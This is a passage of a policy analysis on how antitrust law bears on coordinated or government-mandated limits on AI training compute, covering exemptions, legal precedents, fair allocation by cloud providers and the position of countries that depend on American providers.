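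Officials have been similarly cautious. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The nearest precedent, the 2014 statement on cyber threats that Egan and Heim cited, would cover a warning about a dangerous flaw in a model but does not settle whether rivals may agree on how quickly to develop new models. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026).

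Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that some AI companies want more than guidance and have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had said in September that the companies didn't need a waiver just to talk about safety. These positions are compatible because discussing a risk is legally much safer than agreeing to produce less.

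### What a mandate or an exemption changes

If a regulator sets the budget and companies only obey it, they have not made an agreement with competitors that the Sherman Act could forbid. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a city's rent ceiling was not price-fixing by landlords, because the city had imposed it. The same reasoning should protect developers that follow a compulsory FLOP budget, but not any separate deals they make with each other. Companies may also lawfully lobby together for a limit, even one that would hurt a competitor.

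Informal approval from officials gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and supported their efforts to raise prices. The Court held that this approval did not make the scheme legal, because the companies had not used the formal procedure Congress had set up for obtaining immunity. The same problem could arise in the opening phase of Aguirre's plan, in which the American government would ask companies to halt their largest runs. Each company could safely agree to the request by itself, but a joint promise among them would be riskier.

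| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Risk from US agencies | Risk from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The companies | High | High |
| Private agreement that follows agency guidance | The companies | Low while the guidance lasts | Remains, though courts may find the guidance persuasive |
| Private agreement under a statutory exemption | The companies, within the terms of the exemption | Low | Low |
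| Government mandate | The regulator | Low | Low |

Private lawsuits matter because a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Existing statutes give companies only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it reduces damages for companies that notify the government, but it was not written for agreements to do less research.

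An antitrust exemption and a government mandate could produce the same FLOP limit, but they differ in who sets it. An exemption would let the leading companies choose a limit that suited them, and a smaller rival could not sue over it. Under a mandate, a public authority would set the limit, and the rival could argue its case to the authority and appeal the decision. A mandate therefore suits a FLOP budget better, although the leading companies will still try to influence the limit.

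Neither would protect companies from the law of other countries. EU competition law expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In September 2026, the Commission's competition chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Remedies for unfair allocation

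**Separating the allocator from AI development.** Governments could force cloud companies to sell their AI laboratories and their stakes in others. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it would be slow and disruptive, and companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. A simpler option is for the regulator to set allowances, choose the counting formula and hear appeals, while the provider only supplies chip-hours and carries out the regulator's instructions. Provider staff who handle allocation records would work separately from the company's AI researchers. A public allocator would also need to be separate from AI development, because an agency that trained its own models would be competing with its applicants.

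Providers should have a duty to apply the same counting rules, warnings and grace periods to their own laboratories as to outside customers. A regulator could test this by comparing how often each group was suspended and how long its appeals took. But with only a handful of very large developers, these statistics would prove little, so the regulator would have to examine individual cases. The duty should be part of the budget law because ordinary competition law can be far too slow to help a developer whose run has stopped. The CMA recommended action on the cloud almost two years after starting its market investigation, and another eight months passed before AWS and Microsoft agreed to voluntary changes.

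**Reserves for entrants.** A reserve gives a new company a compute allowance, but the company also needs access to chips. The new company that received 9 units in the earlier example could perform 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 63 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $126 million, and a provider might prefer to keep its best clusters for established customers. A useful reserve would therefore combine the allowance with a right to rent machines on ordinary terms, and researchers would also need a subsidy.

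Exempting small providers from reporting is riskier than exempting small customers. A provider with 1,000 H100s could supply about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a developer that rented from five of them could exceed a limit of 5 × 10^25 without appearing in the ledger. A better rule would require small providers to report only the identity and chip-hours of their larger customers, using free software from the regulator. The public would then pay much of the fixed cost of reporting, which would otherwise favour large providers such as AWS.

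Portable allowances and the regulator's control of counting deserve priority, since without them a provider could undermine the other remedies through its everyday decisions.

### Countries that rely on American providers

Seven American companies (AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Anthropic) had about 72 per cent of the world's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the United States imposed a FLOP budget through them, the limit would also affect developers in countries that had no vote on it. A British start-up might have to appeal to an American regulator to finish a model it was training in London.

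Europeans already worry about this kind of dependence. According to the opinion article *Why the CMA must act now on cloud* (McCluggage, 2026), the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had his Microsoft account suspended in early 2025 after American sanctions. The exact sequence of events is disputed, but foreign governments could reasonably fear similar treatment for their AI companies. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had already ranked countries by how much American hardware they could have.

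Heim and colleagues warned that such oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments. If customers switched to local providers, competition would increase, but those customers might also escape the budget. Foreign governments would have more reason to join if they helped set the limit, kept the identities of their own developers in a national ledger and heard those developers' appeals. The United States could then require its providers to enforce a foreign developer's limit only on the instructions of the developer's own government, but it would have to give up its power to cut off the developer unilaterally.
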